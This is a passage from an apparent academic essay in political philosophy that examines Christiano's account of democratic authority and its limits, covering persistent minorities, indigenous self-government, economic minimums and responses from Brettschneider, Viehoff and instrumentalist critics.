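A minority can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the farmers study the north carefully and pass ten laws that suit the fishing families fairly well. The families might be above any reasonable threshold without having influenced any of them. Or suppose the farmers let the families decide where to build a breakwater, and they choose a place where it silts up the harbour and ruins the fishing. They have had input, but their interests may now fall below the threshold.

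Christiano could bring the tests closer together by counting the three fundamental interests among those that society must satisfy. The families living under the farmers' well-researched laws would then fall short of the outcome standard, because they would still be unable to correct the farmers' bias or see that their opinions mattered. But this change does not help with the breakwater case. The families may need the farmers' help, and may be entitled to it if they no longer have an economic minimum, but it would be strange to say that the farmers treated them unjustly by letting them decide.

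The requirement of input also fits better with the rest of the theory. Christiano says in his reply that democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum are together sufficient for public equality. If so, a persistent minority could not violate public equality in a society that had all three, unless democracy itself includes some minimum of influence, which is plausible. A separate standard for outcomes would be a fourth condition, so Christiano would have to give up the claim that the other three are sufficient.

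However, input is difficult to measure without looking at outcomes. If the farmers let the fishing families choose the colour of the postboxes and settle two other trivial matters, the families have won three votes in ten but have hardly more influence than before. They do have some influence if they persuade the farmers to change the school bill, even if they still vote against it and lose. Measuring input therefore requires knowing which decisions matter to a group and whether its efforts ever change them. The best evidence that they do not is a long series of important laws that all go against the group. The minimum outcome standard may be most useful as evidence of whether a group has any real influence.

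Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, argues that citizens have a duty to comply with democratic decisions only if the results meet a minimum threshold of equality. People who lose a vote can normally hope that they may be in the majority next time. An entrenched minority, in his terms, has interests consistently at odds with the majority's and cannot reasonably expect to change the majority's mind. Greenaway takes his model from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who holds that a moral principle can be overridden once the consequences of following it become bad enough. Greenaway therefore tends to describe the minority's duty as overridden, whereas Christiano thinks the reason to obey no longer exists.

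In contrast, *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, a Duke University thesis, treats whether the minority has a voice in political life as the key to the problem. This is closer to Christiano's requirement of input. But a voice matters to the fishing families largely because it might change something. If the farmers listen politely ten times and then vote as they had planned, the families have explained themselves but still cannot affect the law.

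### Self-government and consultation

Christiano proposes partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation for persistent minorities. He builds on the philosopher Allen Buchanan's theory that a group may have a right to secede as a remedy for certain injustices, and adds persistent minority status to the injustices that call for a remedy.

On the island, partial autonomy would mean letting the fishing families decide some matters for themselves. Suppose three of the ten issues mainly concern the north: the language of the school, the fishing season and the use of the shore. If the fishing families settle these three, each of them gets her way on three issues and each farmer on seven. The average across all islanders falls from 6 issues to 5.4, so someone who cared only about satisfying as many preferences as possible would oppose the change. But Christiano's argument for equal votes applies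 to people with roughly equal stakes. The farmers have little at stake in the language of a northern school, so an equal vote on it gave them more say than they had a claim to.

Giving the fishing families extra votes would be much less useful. With two votes each, they would have eighty votes to the farmers' sixty, and the farmers would become the persistent minority. Proportional representation would not help either, because the families would have forty seats out of a hundred and would keep losing. As long as the blocs remain fixed, the island has to divide up the questions or require the two groups to agree.

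Federal systems do this by reserving some questions for regions, which lets a regional majority prevail against most of the country. People who identify democracy with majority rule therefore tend to regard federalism as a departure from democracy. Abizadeh replies that unequal procedures of this kind are sometimes necessary for democratic equality in real conditions, even though strict majority rule satisfies a set of formal conditions of equality. Christiano needs this point too, but Abizadeh puts it more radically. Christiano presents autonomy as a remedy for something that has gone wrong, whereas Abizadeh denies that federalism takes anything away from democracy. Da Silva (2024), in *Another Democratic Case for Federalism*, also argues that federalism can address the problem of persistent minorities, and claims that supporters of all the leading accounts of democracy have several reasons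 to favour it.

Autonomy can create new minorities. A self-governing French-speaking region in Ontario would contain English speakers, who might then lose every vote there. Autonomy also works only for questions that each group can decide separately. The fishing families could run their own school, but they could hardly have their own policy on the island's defence or currency. If the two groups could decide nearly everything separately, it would be doubtful whether they shared a common world. Christiano accepts that a single state may govern more than one common world, as empires and some deeply divided federations do.

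Consultation is meant for questions the two groups must settle together, and its value depends on what happens if they disagree. A right to a hearing would leave the farmers free to do as they liked, while a right to delay or block a bill would give them a reason to compromise. Ten suggests other devices, such as an upper house with limited powers, which could bring neglected arguments and points of view into the assembly even without a veto. He thinks whether they would reduce injustice is an empirical question. These devices seem more likely to help where the majority is ignorant of the minority's interests than where it understands them and still disagrees about what is just.

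### Peoples who joined by conquest

Christiano considers indigenous groups in some societies the clearest examples of persistent minorities. He notes that his remedies resemble those international law now proposes for indigenous peoples, who may claim some political autonomy or a system of consultation.

Cindy Holder objects that Christiano takes too little account of how these peoples came to share a state with the majority. Force and fraud created some societies, yet his theory seems to require the victims' descendants to go along with whatever those societies decide democratically. If the farmers' grandparents had seized the north, the fishing families might ask why they needed a remedy for losing the island's votes when their affairs should never have been put to an island-wide vote. In a passage that Christiano quotes, Holder suggests that where a state has wrongfully bound people together,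 undoing those ties and forming new ones should come first.

Christiano agrees with much of this. He holds that conquest clearly violates public equality, and he observes that Spanish defenders of the conquest of America often denied that Native Americans were the equals of Christian Europeans. He also accepts that the injustice continues. Holder describes an arrangement in which the majority's decisions are supposed to affect indigenous people deeply, while indigenous people's decisions are supposed to have hardly any effect on the majority. Christiano says this plainly violates democratic principles as he understands them. He admits, though, that his theory starts from an existing community and does not explain how to remedy past injustices.

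He disagrees about priorities because he thinks replacing unjust treatment with just treatment comes before repairing old wrongs. He also thinks the need for repair tends to fade over generations if people are treated justly in the meantime. For example, migrants to America from southern and eastern Europe were treated very badly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but few people now think their descendants are owed redress. The wrongs done to Native Americans and African Americans do seem to call for redress, but he finds it hard to separate that judgment from the injustice they still suffer. He guesses that much of the interest in redress would disappear if the present injustice ended.

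The comparison with European migrants is not very persuasive for peoples who lost a territory. The migrants came to join a society and lacked equal treatment within it. An indigenous people may want its own government back, which equal treatment in someone else's legislature does not provide.

The disagreement matters even if both sides recommend self-government today. Suppose the island's northerners found allies among the farmers and began to win about half the votes. They would no longer be a persistent minority, so Christiano's argument for autonomy as a remedy would no longer apply. If their claim rested on the seizure of the north, their success in the assembly would not affect it. Christiano could reply that the farmers' grandchildren have lives and interests too, and that nobody can undo three generations of shared roads, courts and marriages without new injustice. That is a good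 reason not to expel anyone or abolish the common institutions overnight, but a weaker reason to deny the northerners control of their own affairs.

### People too poor to use their rights

Unlike the fishing families, who vote but always lose, a person in severe poverty may find it difficult to use her vote at all. A cleaner who works nights and sleeps in her car, for example, has the same legal rights as everyone else to vote, speak and stand for office. But she can hardly exercise them, because she has no time to compare the candidates and cannot afford to lose a shift by attending a meeting.

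In a passage of the book that Ten cites, Christiano says that an assembly's authority is "significantly weakened" if it fails to secure an economic minimum. He says this limit has the same structure as the limits set by democratic and liberal rights, but a slightly different nature. An assembly that bans the cleaner from voting violates her right directly, while one that leaves her in poverty deprives her of the means to use it. The ban also breaks a negative requirement, so only that law loses its authority. The minimum is a positive requirement, which the assembly breaks by not doing enough. Since no particular law causes the failure, the loss has to affect the assembly's authority generally.

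In his later replies, Christiano lists a basic economic minimum beside democracy and liberal rights as something that publicly realises equality. This makes failing to provide the minimum look more like a direct violation of equality. The difference would matter to a cleaner who lacks the minimum but still votes at every election. If the minimum is only a means to exercising her rights, the assembly could answer that she evidently can exercise them without it. But if providing it is part of how a society shows that it regards her as an equal, she has a complaint however well she manages.

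It is unclear how authority can weaken without disappearing, since it seems that a citizen either has to set aside her objections, as the taxpayer did, or does not. Christiano's statement that people without the minimum need not recognise "as extensive a right to rule" suggests that the assembly loses its right to settle some questions for them but not others. The cleaner might have no duty to obey an ordinance against sleeping in car parks, which penalises her for a need that the assembly has failed to meet, but she would still have to obey the speed limit. Alternatively, all her duties of obedience might remain but give way more easily to competing reasons.

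Ten complains that Christiano does not make clear whether authority weakens for everyone or only for those who lack the minimum. Ten thinks a clear failure to secure the minimum should weaken authority for everyone, for the same reason that he thinks a violation of liberal rights concerns every citizen. The same uncertainty arises for persistent minorities. In his reply to critics, Christiano says that they undercut the assembly's authority but does not say for whom, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they undermine it "at least with respect to the minority".

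There is a good case for limiting the loss of authority to the people who lack an effective say. Suppose the cleaner's former landlord decided to pay less tax because the assembly had neglected her. He has had his full say in the tax, and her poverty should not reduce what he owes. By withholding it, he would be putting his own judgment above everyone else's, including hers, and he might also be keeping money that the state could have used to house her. Ten is right that her situation concerns him, but he ought to respond by voting and campaigning for a better system of support. Likewise, the farmers on the island have to obey the laws they made without the fishing families, even if those families do not.

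Ten also asks why Christiano singles out money, since education too affects how well people can use their rights. If every failure to provide such means weakened democratic authority, many unjust results would weaken it, and it would be hard to separate the value of the procedure from the value of its results. Christiano could include basic schooling in the minimum, since a citizen who cannot read is at a disadvantage in politics. But he requires only enough means to exercise the rights, not equal means, and people soon disagree about how much is enough, though the case for including literacy is much stronger than the case for including a university degree.

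### Whether the theory ends up judging results

Ten's broader objection is that Christiano has stopped judging democracy by its procedures. Christiano began by arguing that an equal say gives a law authority even if the law is unjust. With the minimum outcome standard, he accepts that authority can fail even where everyone has a vote, liberal rights and enough money, because one group's interests are still not sufficiently satisfied. Ten sees no reason to then make an exception only for persistent minorities. The prisoners and migrants Ten mentions may suffer far more than the fishing families, who still have their boats and homes. And no one may have intended the families' situation, since it results from how interests happen to cluster.

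Christiano replies that a persistent minority is a special case because it cannot affect the law, not because of how much its members suffer. Requiring a minimum of input still leaves the assembly free to reach many incompatible decisions, including some that are seriously unjust. He could add that public equality does not depend only on what people intend. Nobody designed the island's blocs, but once the farmers can see that the fishing families never win, they are choosing to keep the rules that produce this result.

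This reply is convincing about prisoners who have kept their votes. They are worse off than the fishing families, but they and their relatives can look for allies among churches that dislike long sentences or taxpayers who resent the cost of prisons, and they may win on other issues meanwhile. Prisoners who have lost their votes can complain of exclusion as well as cruelty. It is less certain that Christiano's theory supports them, because his example of a small but clear violation concerns a citizen who has done no wrong, and people disagree about whether a serious crime justifies taking away the vote.

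Migrants present a harder problem. Someone who has lived and worked in a country for fifteen years shares in its common world almost as fully as any citizen, but she may have no vote. Christiano's argument about the fishing families would apply even more strongly to her, and it would not need a threshold for outcomes. A person still waiting at the border usually does not share the common world to the same degree. Even if the country treats her very badly, its laws keep their authority over its own citizens, though the wrong done to her may outweigh their duty to obey. Because Christiano treats authority as a relation among people who decide things together, he has to accept that a comfortable but outvoted minority affects an assembly's authority more deeply than a desperate family at the border does. Many people will find this hard to accept.

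Cerovac (2015), in *How the Principle of Public Equality Introduces Substance in Democratic Proceduralism*, finds the concern with results elsewhere in the theory too, for example in Christiano's rejection of lotteries. The island could settle each issue by drawing one ballot at random, which would give everyone an equal chance of deciding. Cerovac reports that Christiano finds this kind of equality insufficient, because people could not deliberate, negotiate and exchange political support to the advantage of all. Cerovac takes this to be partly an argument about outcomes. He concludes that among equally fair procedures, the legitimate one is the one that produces the best results.

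Cerovac's example is particularly awkward for Christiano when there is a persistent minority. The fishing families would win four votes in ten on average in a lottery, and they would lose little by giving up negotiation, since the farmers never need to negotiate with them. Cerovac makes a similar point about direct democracy, and Christiano replies that he prefers representative government because it gives everyone more political power, not because it makes them better off. He could not easily give the same answer here, because a lottery would give the families more power than majority voting does.

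Partial autonomy is still a better remedy than a lottery, which might let the fishing families choose the road signs while the farmers went on running the families' school. To defend that preference, Christiano has to look at results, because he must consider which decisions matter most to the families and what each procedure would probably do for them. He accepts that outcomes matter where public equality itself is at stake. But he can use results to choose between procedures without accepting Ten's stronger conclusion that any sufficiently grave injustice undercuts authority. Once the island has a procedure that gives both groups some real influence, a farmer or a fisherman who thinks its taxes are unjust still has to pay them.

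## Brettschneider's view that violations outweigh democratic authority without cancelling it

Corey Brettschneider, a political theorist at Brown University, would agree with Christiano that the registrar should refuse to strike the sect's members off the electoral roll. He also thinks that democracy and individual rights rest on the same values, and that a court may sometimes strike down a law that violates them. He worries that public equality is too sectarian a standard for courts to enforce, but his main disagreement with Christiano is about what happens to the law's authority. Christiano thinks the violation undercuts that authority, so the registrar has no duty to obey the law. Brettschneider thinks the violation is only countervailing, meaning that the registrar still has a duty to obey the law but a stronger duty outweighs it.

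Brettschneider calls the weaker duty pro tanto, meaning that it counts in favour of obeying without settling the matter. It arises because citizens took part in making the law. If a colonel who had seized power banned the sect's worship by decree, nobody else would have had a say. But if a legislature passed the same ban, the sect's members would have voted in the election for that legislature, and their representatives would have spoken in the debate. Brettschneider suggests that even a severely unjust law may keep some authority because it came from an assembly rather than a dictator. On Christiano's account, the sect has no more duty to obey the legislature's ban than it would have to obey the colonel's.

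### Broken promises and accepted punishment

Brettschneider compares the law to a promise. A woman who has promised to meet a friend for coffee sees an accident on the way and stops to help the victim. She is right to stop, but the promise still binds her to some extent, so she ought to apologise or meet her friend later. Brettschneider thinks she owes this because of the particular promise she made, and not just out of respect for promising in general.

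Christiano can accept all this, because he agrees that some limits on authority are countervailing. The accident had nothing to do with what the woman promised, just as the wrong an unjust war does to foreigners is independent of the equality that gives a vote its authority. But in the case of the sect, the majority's decision itself denies equality. That case is more like a promise to help a friend cheat his sister out of her inheritance. Christiano points out that keeping a promise to do something seriously immoral may have no value at all. A woman who breaks such a promise may owe her friend an apology for having misled him, but she needn't offer to help him cheat his sister later.

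Civil disobedience, in which people openly and peacefully break a law they think unjust, seems to give Brettschneider better support. He cites the philosopher John Rawls and Martin Luther King Jr., who both held that such people should accept their punishment. Brettschneider admits it is unclear whether they thought accepting punishment showed respect for law in general or for the particular law. He argues that it should show both, and that people who accept punishment recognise some authority in the law they were right to break.

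Christiano replies that willingness to accept punishment can show good faith and general fidelity to law, and that nonviolent opposition requires it. Neither point implies that the broken law has authority. He also doubts that King's example helps, since the laws King opposed lacked strong democratic credentials. Much of the American South kept black citizens from voting at the time, so it is hard to see King's acceptance of jail as respect for a decision in which everyone had an equal say.

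Changing who made the law is one way to test the two explanations. Suppose a member of the sect preaches in the town square despite the legislature's ban and goes quietly when the police arrest her. If she goes quietly partly out of respect for the majority's decision, she should have less reason to do so when the ban comes from an official who had no power to issue it. But she would still want to show her sincerity, avoid violence and respect the courts. Those reasons seem sufficient in both cases, so her behaviour is at best weak evidence that the legislature's ban has authority.

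### What a court cannot supply

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the United States Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against burning the American flag because it restricted political speech. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such a ruling takes nothing away from democracy, because it strengthens everyone's equality and citizens can still take part in the public argument about whether it was right.

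Brettschneider supports the ruling but thinks something was lost because citizens did not endorse the freedom it protected through their representatives, as they would have if the Texas legislature had repealed the law or never passed it. He had developed this point in *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory* (2005), where he argues that equality, autonomy and reciprocity support both fair procedures and certain results. Judging only by results would ignore whether a majority or a court protected free speech, and judging only by procedures would make a majority that suppressed free speech as democratic as one that protected it.

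The legal theorist Alon Harel defended Dworkin's conclusion by arguing that when a court protects rights, it makes citizens live up to their own deepest convictions, so in a sense they take part in its decision. Brettschneider replies that some citizens actually reject the values behind those rights, and that the court is overruling them.

Christiano agrees that it would have been better if the legislature had made the right decision, because the decision would then have had a kind of justice that no court can give it. But he denies that the court destroys anything of value when it strikes down the wrong decision. On his view, Texas lost something when its legislature passed the ban, and the court's ruling took nothing more away.

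Brettschneider and Christiano therefore both think it is best if a legislature protects free speech, second best if a court does, and worst if the ban stands. The flag-burning case shows that the Court's intervention was worse than a good vote would have been, but it doesn't show that the bad vote still had authority. Coletti, who starts from Christiano's theory, argues that judicial review always has a "politico-moral cost". Christiano could accept this if it means the lack of a proper democratic decision.

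### Whether democracy becomes only a means

Brettschneider also argues that Christiano's view risks making democracy valuable only for its results, as a smoke alarm is valuable only because it warns people of fires. An alarm that stays silent during a fire is useless. Similarly, if a legislature's decision has no authority when it violates equality, perhaps the legislature only ever had authority because it tended to protect equality. Brettschneider thinks a procedure with intrinsic authority must keep some of it even when the results are bad. He concludes that Christiano may have to give up either the intrinsic authority of democracy or the claim that a violation cancels it.

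Christiano answers that something can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions. People usually value pleasure for its own sake, yet the pleasure a sadist takes in someone's pain may have no value. Christiano needs this view of pleasure only to be coherent, not correct, because it would then also be coherent to say that democratic decisions are valuable in themselves except when they clearly violate equality.

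He takes the idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that philosophers often confuse two contrasts. One is between final goods, which people value as ends, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The other is between intrinsic goods, whose value is unconditional, and extrinsic goods, whose value depends on some condition. Christiano uses "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls "final". In her terms, he thinks democracy is a final good but an extrinsic one, because its value is conditional.

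Brettschneider could insist on a stricter use of the word "intrinsic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* entry describes a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who asked whether a thing would still be good if it existed entirely alone. Democracy might well fail this test, but that wouldn't show it was only a means to something else.

The rest of Christiano's theory also shows that he does not value democracy just for its results. He holds that an unjust tax has no less authority than a just one, and that the authority of a just tax depends on whether a legislature or an autocrat imposed it.

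But coherence alone doesn't show that Christiano is right. Cruelty might cancel the value of the sadist's pleasure, or it might be a great evil that outweighs a small good. Christiano's reason for thinking that violating equality cancels the value of a vote is that a vote can't express everyone's equality when the majority uses it to deny someone's. A critic might reply that such a vote still expresses equality, but less than usual, which would leave room for Brettschneider's weaker duty.

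### The blameless citizen who may not vote

In his best argument against Brettschneider, Christiano returns to the innocent citizen whom a legislature bars from voting. Suppose the ban covers the next two elections. He argues that Brettschneider can't explain why such a small violation justifies overturning the decision. If every democratic decision has weight because a democratic assembly made it, this one does too. The only consideration against it is the loss of one person's vote in two elections, which would almost certainly not have changed either result.

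Whatever fixed weight Brettschneider gives to democratic decisions, a clear violation that weighs less would have to stand. Suppose a decision always has a weight of 10 because a legislature made it, and excluding the whole sect is a wrong with a weight of 50. The wrong outweighs the decision, as it should. But if barring one woman from two elections is a wrong with a weight of only 4, the order against her would have to stand.

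He could reply that 4 is too low because it reflects only the lost votes. The legislature has also singled the woman out and shown everyone that it does not regard her as an equal. Christiano can hardly dismiss this, given how much weight he puts on being recognised as an equal. If the insult brings the wrong up to 20, the wrong outweighs the decision.

This is a good reply, but it commits Brettschneider to more than he may want. To deal with every similar case, he would have to say that any clear violation of equality, however little the victim loses, outweighs the legislature's decision. The decision would still have weight, but never enough to justify enforcing it.

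### Letting the weight vary

Brettschneider could instead say that a democratic decision has less weight when it clearly violates equality. Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, explains how a reason can lose weight in this way. Suppose you see Tom Grabit come out of a library, pull a book from under his shirt, laugh and hurry away. You have good reason to believe that he stole it. If you then learn that Tom has an identical twin, you have less reason to blame Tom, but you must still have some, because learning of a third identical brother would weaken it further.

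Schroeder concludes that undercutting comes in degrees, and suggests that complete undercutting is the extreme case. For Brettschneider, the clarity of a violation could reduce the weight of a democratic order, as the extra brothers reduce the weight of the reason in Schroeder's example. The order against the woman is so clearly unequal that its weight might fall from 10 to 1. A wrong with a weight of only 4 would then outweigh it.

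Brettschneider suggests something similar in his earlier article, drawing on a practice of American courts. Judges normally presume that a law is valid if the legislature followed the proper procedures. If the law violates a basic right, they presume that it is invalid, and its defenders must show a "compelling interest" in keeping it. This rule would give the right answer about the woman. But the defenders would have to appeal to the law's purpose, because a majority vote would no longer be enough. The presumption therefore comes close to giving the vote no weight.

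Brettschneider has to say that the weight of a decision that clearly violates equality never falls to zero, to keep his own view, and that it always falls below the weight of the violation, to answer Christiano. If clear violations could be arbitrarily small, the decision's weight would have to shrink with the violation, which would be absurd, because a law should not lose authority by doing less harm. He can avoid this by saying that every clear violation has some minimum seriousness, since it denies that someone is an equal. The decision could then always keep a weight just below that minimum.

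Letting the weight vary also helps with partly hidden violations, such as closing the polling stations near the sect's homes with a plausible excuse for each closure. It seems more natural to say that such measures lose authority gradually as the evidence builds up than that they lose it all at once when the exclusion becomes clear. Christiano could accept this too, since he allows that authority can weaken without disappearing when an assembly fails to secure an economic minimum. He and Brettschneider would then disagree only about whether any authority is left once a violation is clear.

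### Small, grave and disputed violations

Brettschneider thinks some violations are too small to justify striking down a law. His example is a ban on holiday lights above a certain brightness, which slightly restricts freedom of expression. He would let it stand out of respect for the majority. Christiano would presumably let it stand too, because the brightness of people's lights has little to do with the core of that freedom.

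The woman barred from voting loses a core right completely, even if only for two elections, so Christiano thinks the order has no authority. On his view, the registrar should let her vote, and a court could strike down the order if courts reliably distinguish such violations from other laws. On Brettschneider's view, the registrar would have to turn her away if democratic decisions had a fixed weight of 10 and the wrong weighed only 4. But if Brettschneider counts the insult to her, or lets the order's weight fall, he can agree with Christiano that she should vote. They would still disagree about whether the registrar had any duty to stop her.

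The Virginia law against interracial marriage that the Supreme Court struck down in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) is an example of a grave violation. Brettschneider argues that the law attacked people's autonomy in one of the most important decisions of their lives and gave legal sanction to racial bigotry. He thinks these wrongs outweighed the loss from overruling the state's representatives. On Christiano's view, the law had no democratic authority that needed to be outweighed. Both would say that a clerk who issued a marriage licence to an interracial couple before the ruling acted rightly, though Brettschneider would add that she failed in a lesser duty.

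That lesser duty could change what someone ought to do if her other reasons were evenly balanced. For example, the danger of starting a riot might give the member of the sect exactly as much reason to stay at home as her faith gives her to go to worship. She ought then to stay at home if the ban still has a little authority, but she may do either if it has none. Christiano's answer seems better here, because it would be strange if the vote that took away her freedom to worship also gave her a reason not to use it.

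Brettschneider expects his view and Christiano's to differ more over economic rights, where people often disagree about whether the state has done enough. Suppose a legislature introduces a benefit that it says will cover rent and food. Some economists agree, while others calculate that it is too low in the cities. Brettschneider thinks a court should leave the law alone as long as the disagreement is reasonable, even if the benefit falls below the economic minimum. He thinks Christiano would have to let the court intervene whenever an economic policy failed to secure the minimum.

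This seems to misread Christiano, who says that a violation cancels authority only if it is clear. If informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is enough, the legislature has not clearly violated public equality. And since a failure to secure the minimum weakens the assembly's authority in general, as Ten reports, a court might have no law it could usefully strike down. Striking down the benefit would leave the poor with even less. Both philosophers would therefore leave the law in place, Brettschneider because the legislature's decision deserves respect even if it violated a right, and Christiano because the legislature did not clearly violate public equality.

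Brettschneider and Christiano might disagree more if the evidence became clear. If after five years nobody could seriously deny that thousands of recipients of the benefit were unable to afford both rent and food, Brettschneider would have much less reason to tell a court to defer to the legislature. Christiano would say that the assembly had lost some of its general authority, even if no court ever ruled on the benefit.

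## Other accounts of where the limits come from

Brettschneider and Christiano both derive the limits of democracy from the values that justify it. Whether a limit is internal in this sense or external therefore depends on what one thinks justifies democracy.

John Hart Ely, an American legal scholar, argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should mainly keep the political process open and protect minorities that the majority shuts out of it. On his account, courts have a clearer reason to protect a political rally than a private prayer. Locke held that a legislature gets its power from people who consented to it, and that they cannot hand over a power they never had. Since nobody has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, no legislature can have it either, however large its majority. Dworkin treated the equal status of citizens as a condition of democracy, which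 explains his view of the flag-burning case.

### A fair vote for an unjust war

Suppose a country votes to shell a neighbour's ports until the neighbour sells its grain more cheaply. Every citizen has an equal say, opponents of the war can still publish and march, and the government chooses conscripts by lot. The decision wrongs the people of the neighbouring country, but no citizen of the country that voted can complain that his fellow citizens regard him as an inferior.

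Locke's argument applies to this war, because voters who have no right to kill their neighbours for cheap grain cannot give their legislature that right. Christiano's internal limit applies less clearly. It would apply if the country annexed the ports, because he counts conquest as a clear violation of public equality. But this country wants only the grain, and the two peoples share few institutions before or after the war.

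Killing people for grain does deny their equal worth in a way that anyone can see, and Christiano could appeal to this. But public equality would then protect people outside the common world, and he would need to explain why it protects their lives without also giving them a vote. It is simpler to treat the wrong done to them as an external limit.

An external limit also lets the duty to obey depend on what the law requires of each person. A gunner who obeys an order to shell a harbour will kill people, and no duty to his fellow citizens is strong enough to justify that. A shopkeeper whose taxes go mostly to schools and roads contributes very little to the war, so she may still have a duty to pay them. If democratic authority had only internal limits of Christiano's kind, the gunner would seem to have an undefeated duty to fire.

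### Judging democracy by its results

Someone who values democracy only for its results does not need a separate limit to protect foreigners, because their deaths count among the results. Richard Arneson takes this view in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). Valentini, in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, quotes his claim that "systems of governance should be assessed by their consequences". Arneson adds that a person has a moral right to political power only to the extent that giving it to her produces the best consequences overall.

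Valentini sets out a problem that makes instrumentalism attractive. Suppose justice requires the tax system to benefit the poorest people as much as possible, and voters are considering a reform that would cut taxes on the rich and support for the poor. If the poor have a right to that support, it is hard to see how anyone else could have a right to vote it away. Instrumentalists avoid the conflict by denying that anyone has a basic right to vote. They hold that people should have votes because, and as long as, spreading power widely protects justice better than the alternatives do.

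She also explains why it need not be insulting to leave a decision to someone who knows more. Some friends have to split a long restaurant bill before their film starts, and each comes up with a different figure. One of them, Jacopo, has an outstanding record in arithmetic. If they all want the right answer, they have good reason to accept his, and doing so makes nobody inferior. Politics differs from the restaurant because people with power tend to abuse it, and an instrumentalist can favour democracy for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Amartya Sen's claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, since politicians there have to answer to the hungry.

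Other instrumentalists think voters are good at finding the right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, proved that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if the voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if a common prejudice means that each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time about how to treat some group, a majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. An instrumentalist who relied on Condorcet's theorem would therefore expect democracy to lose its authority on questions where most voters share the same error, whether or not anyone could see the error.

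Steven Wall criticised Christiano's use of visibility in *Democracy, Authority and Publicity* (2006). Viehoff cites him in doubting that the interests in correcting bias and being at home in the world can support a duty to obey. An instrumentalist can make a more general objection. If a law lets the police hold a man in secret without trial, his loss of freedom counts against the law whether or not his neighbours ever find out. Visibility matters only because people are more likely to stop a wrong they know about.

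Christiano would reply that citizens disagree about which results are good, so they need a limit that they can all check. The instrumentalist can answer that this confuses what deprives a law of authority with how people find out that it has none. A medicine can be poisonous before anyone has a test for the poison. This answer is good if authority is simply a fact about which laws people would do best to follow. It is weaker if, as Christiano thinks, authority is supposed to settle what people who disagree should do, because a limit that nobody can detect cannot help them do that.

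The instrumentalist account of the duty to obey is also incomplete. To derive a duty from good results, an instrumentalist has to show that people do better by obeying than by judging each law for themselves. That is plausible for most people most of the time, but the argument does not establish a duty in the remaining cases.

### Living together without subjection

Viehoff describes one of these gaps with an example. A tax code works reasonably well, but a second code that differs only by exempting one citizen would be slightly better. If her tax inspector lets her, this citizen can bring about the second code by herself by not paying. Everyone else will carry on as before, so she does not endanger the benefits of having common rules. If only results mattered, she ought to keep her money.

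Viehoff thinks that she ought to pay because otherwise she would be settling a common question through a power that the others do not have. He does not base this duty on respect for other people's judgments. His model is a marriage. A husband and wife may care equally about each other's interests and have the same formal rights, and still not live as equals. If he earns much more and could easily afford to leave, he can get his way about the children's school and the housework by making her aware that he could go. Even a wise partner can threaten equality. In one of his examples, a couple want to lead a Christian life, and one of them is a church deacon who knows far more about what that involves. They might come closer to their ideal if the deacon made all the important decisions, but their relationship would be less equal.

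People who want to relate as equals therefore have to refrain from using such advantages, an ideal Viehoff calls nonsubjection. But they still disagree and still need common rules. If they may not use unequal power to get their way, they can only act together by treating the result of some equal procedure as binding. The result has to bind them whatever it is, because they would start disagreeing again if each followed it only when she thought it right.

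Viehoff offers this different route to obedience because he thinks Christiano's fails. Christiano needs respect for my neighbour's judgment to give me a reason to do what she voted for. Viehoff considers three things that might be valuable about her judgment. If it is her capacity to judge, I can respect that by protecting her freedom to think and speak, and even by giving her a vote, without obeying her. If it is the correctness of her judgment, I can't respect it when I think she is wrong. If it is her autonomy, her gain has to be weighed against my loss. On the island of a hundred voters, each person would gain a hundredth of the control over how ninety-nine others used the shore, and lose nearly all control over her own use of it.

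Viehoff's objections show that respect for judgment does not ground a duty to obey by itself, which is less than he claims. Christiano also thinks that an equal say lets people correct one another's biases and make a world in which they feel at home. Viehoff sets these interests aside as separate foundations for a duty to obey, largely independent of equality. But for Christiano they are part of why an equal say matters, and a neighbour who ignores the vote whenever she disagrees leaves them unprotected.

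If what matters is that nobody has more control than anybody else, as Viehoff argues, then tossing a coin would be as good as voting, because nobody controls the result. Viehoff accepts that a coin toss could bind people, but he thinks there are other reasons to prefer democracy, such as better decisions or the value of taking part in politics.

Estlund objects that a coin toss would satisfy a principle that merely requires equal influence, because it gives everyone none. Christiano replies that it makes no sense to want an equal share of something unless one also thinks that more of it is better, so equality always means equality at the highest possible level. Estlund responds with the example of three friends choosing a film. They may not care much which film they see, and so be content to choose at random, but each can still insist on an equal vote if they do vote. This seems right about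 the friends, but it does little to weaken Christiano's case for voting, because citizens do care what the law is and need some influence over it to correct other people's mistakes. Estlund also accepts that the objection does not apply to Christiano's view as a whole, since it includes a separate reason for wanting people to have more influence.

### Which laws would fail to bind

Viehoff thinks a law can lack authority because the procedure that produced it was too unequal, though the procedure need not be perfectly equal. Every existing democracy falls well short of giving citizens equal control over its laws, but they may still come closer to living as equals by obeying those laws than by each pursuing justice on their own.

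A law can also lack authority because the procedure is too likely to produce injustice. A citizen must not apply this test to each law separately, because even being ready to disobey whenever the vote goes the wrong way threatens equality. A wife whose husband accepts joint decisions only when he agrees with them is not his equal, even if he happens to agree with them all. So the citizen has to ask whether a general rule of disobeying in certain circumstances would do enough for justice to make up for the harm to equality.

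More unusually, Viehoff holds that a mildly unjust law from a fairly equal procedure may lack authority if citizens voted for the wrong reasons. He thinks relationships between equals are valuable partly because each person cares about the other's interests as well as her own. Drawing on Aristotle's definition of tyranny as rule for the rulers' private benefit, he concludes that a majority can be tyrannical in this sense. Suppose homeowners cut the property tax purely to save themselves money, leaving tenants to pay slightly more in other taxes. Christiano would say that the tenants have a duty to pay, since they had an equal say and have lost no core right, but on Viehoff's account they may have no such duty.

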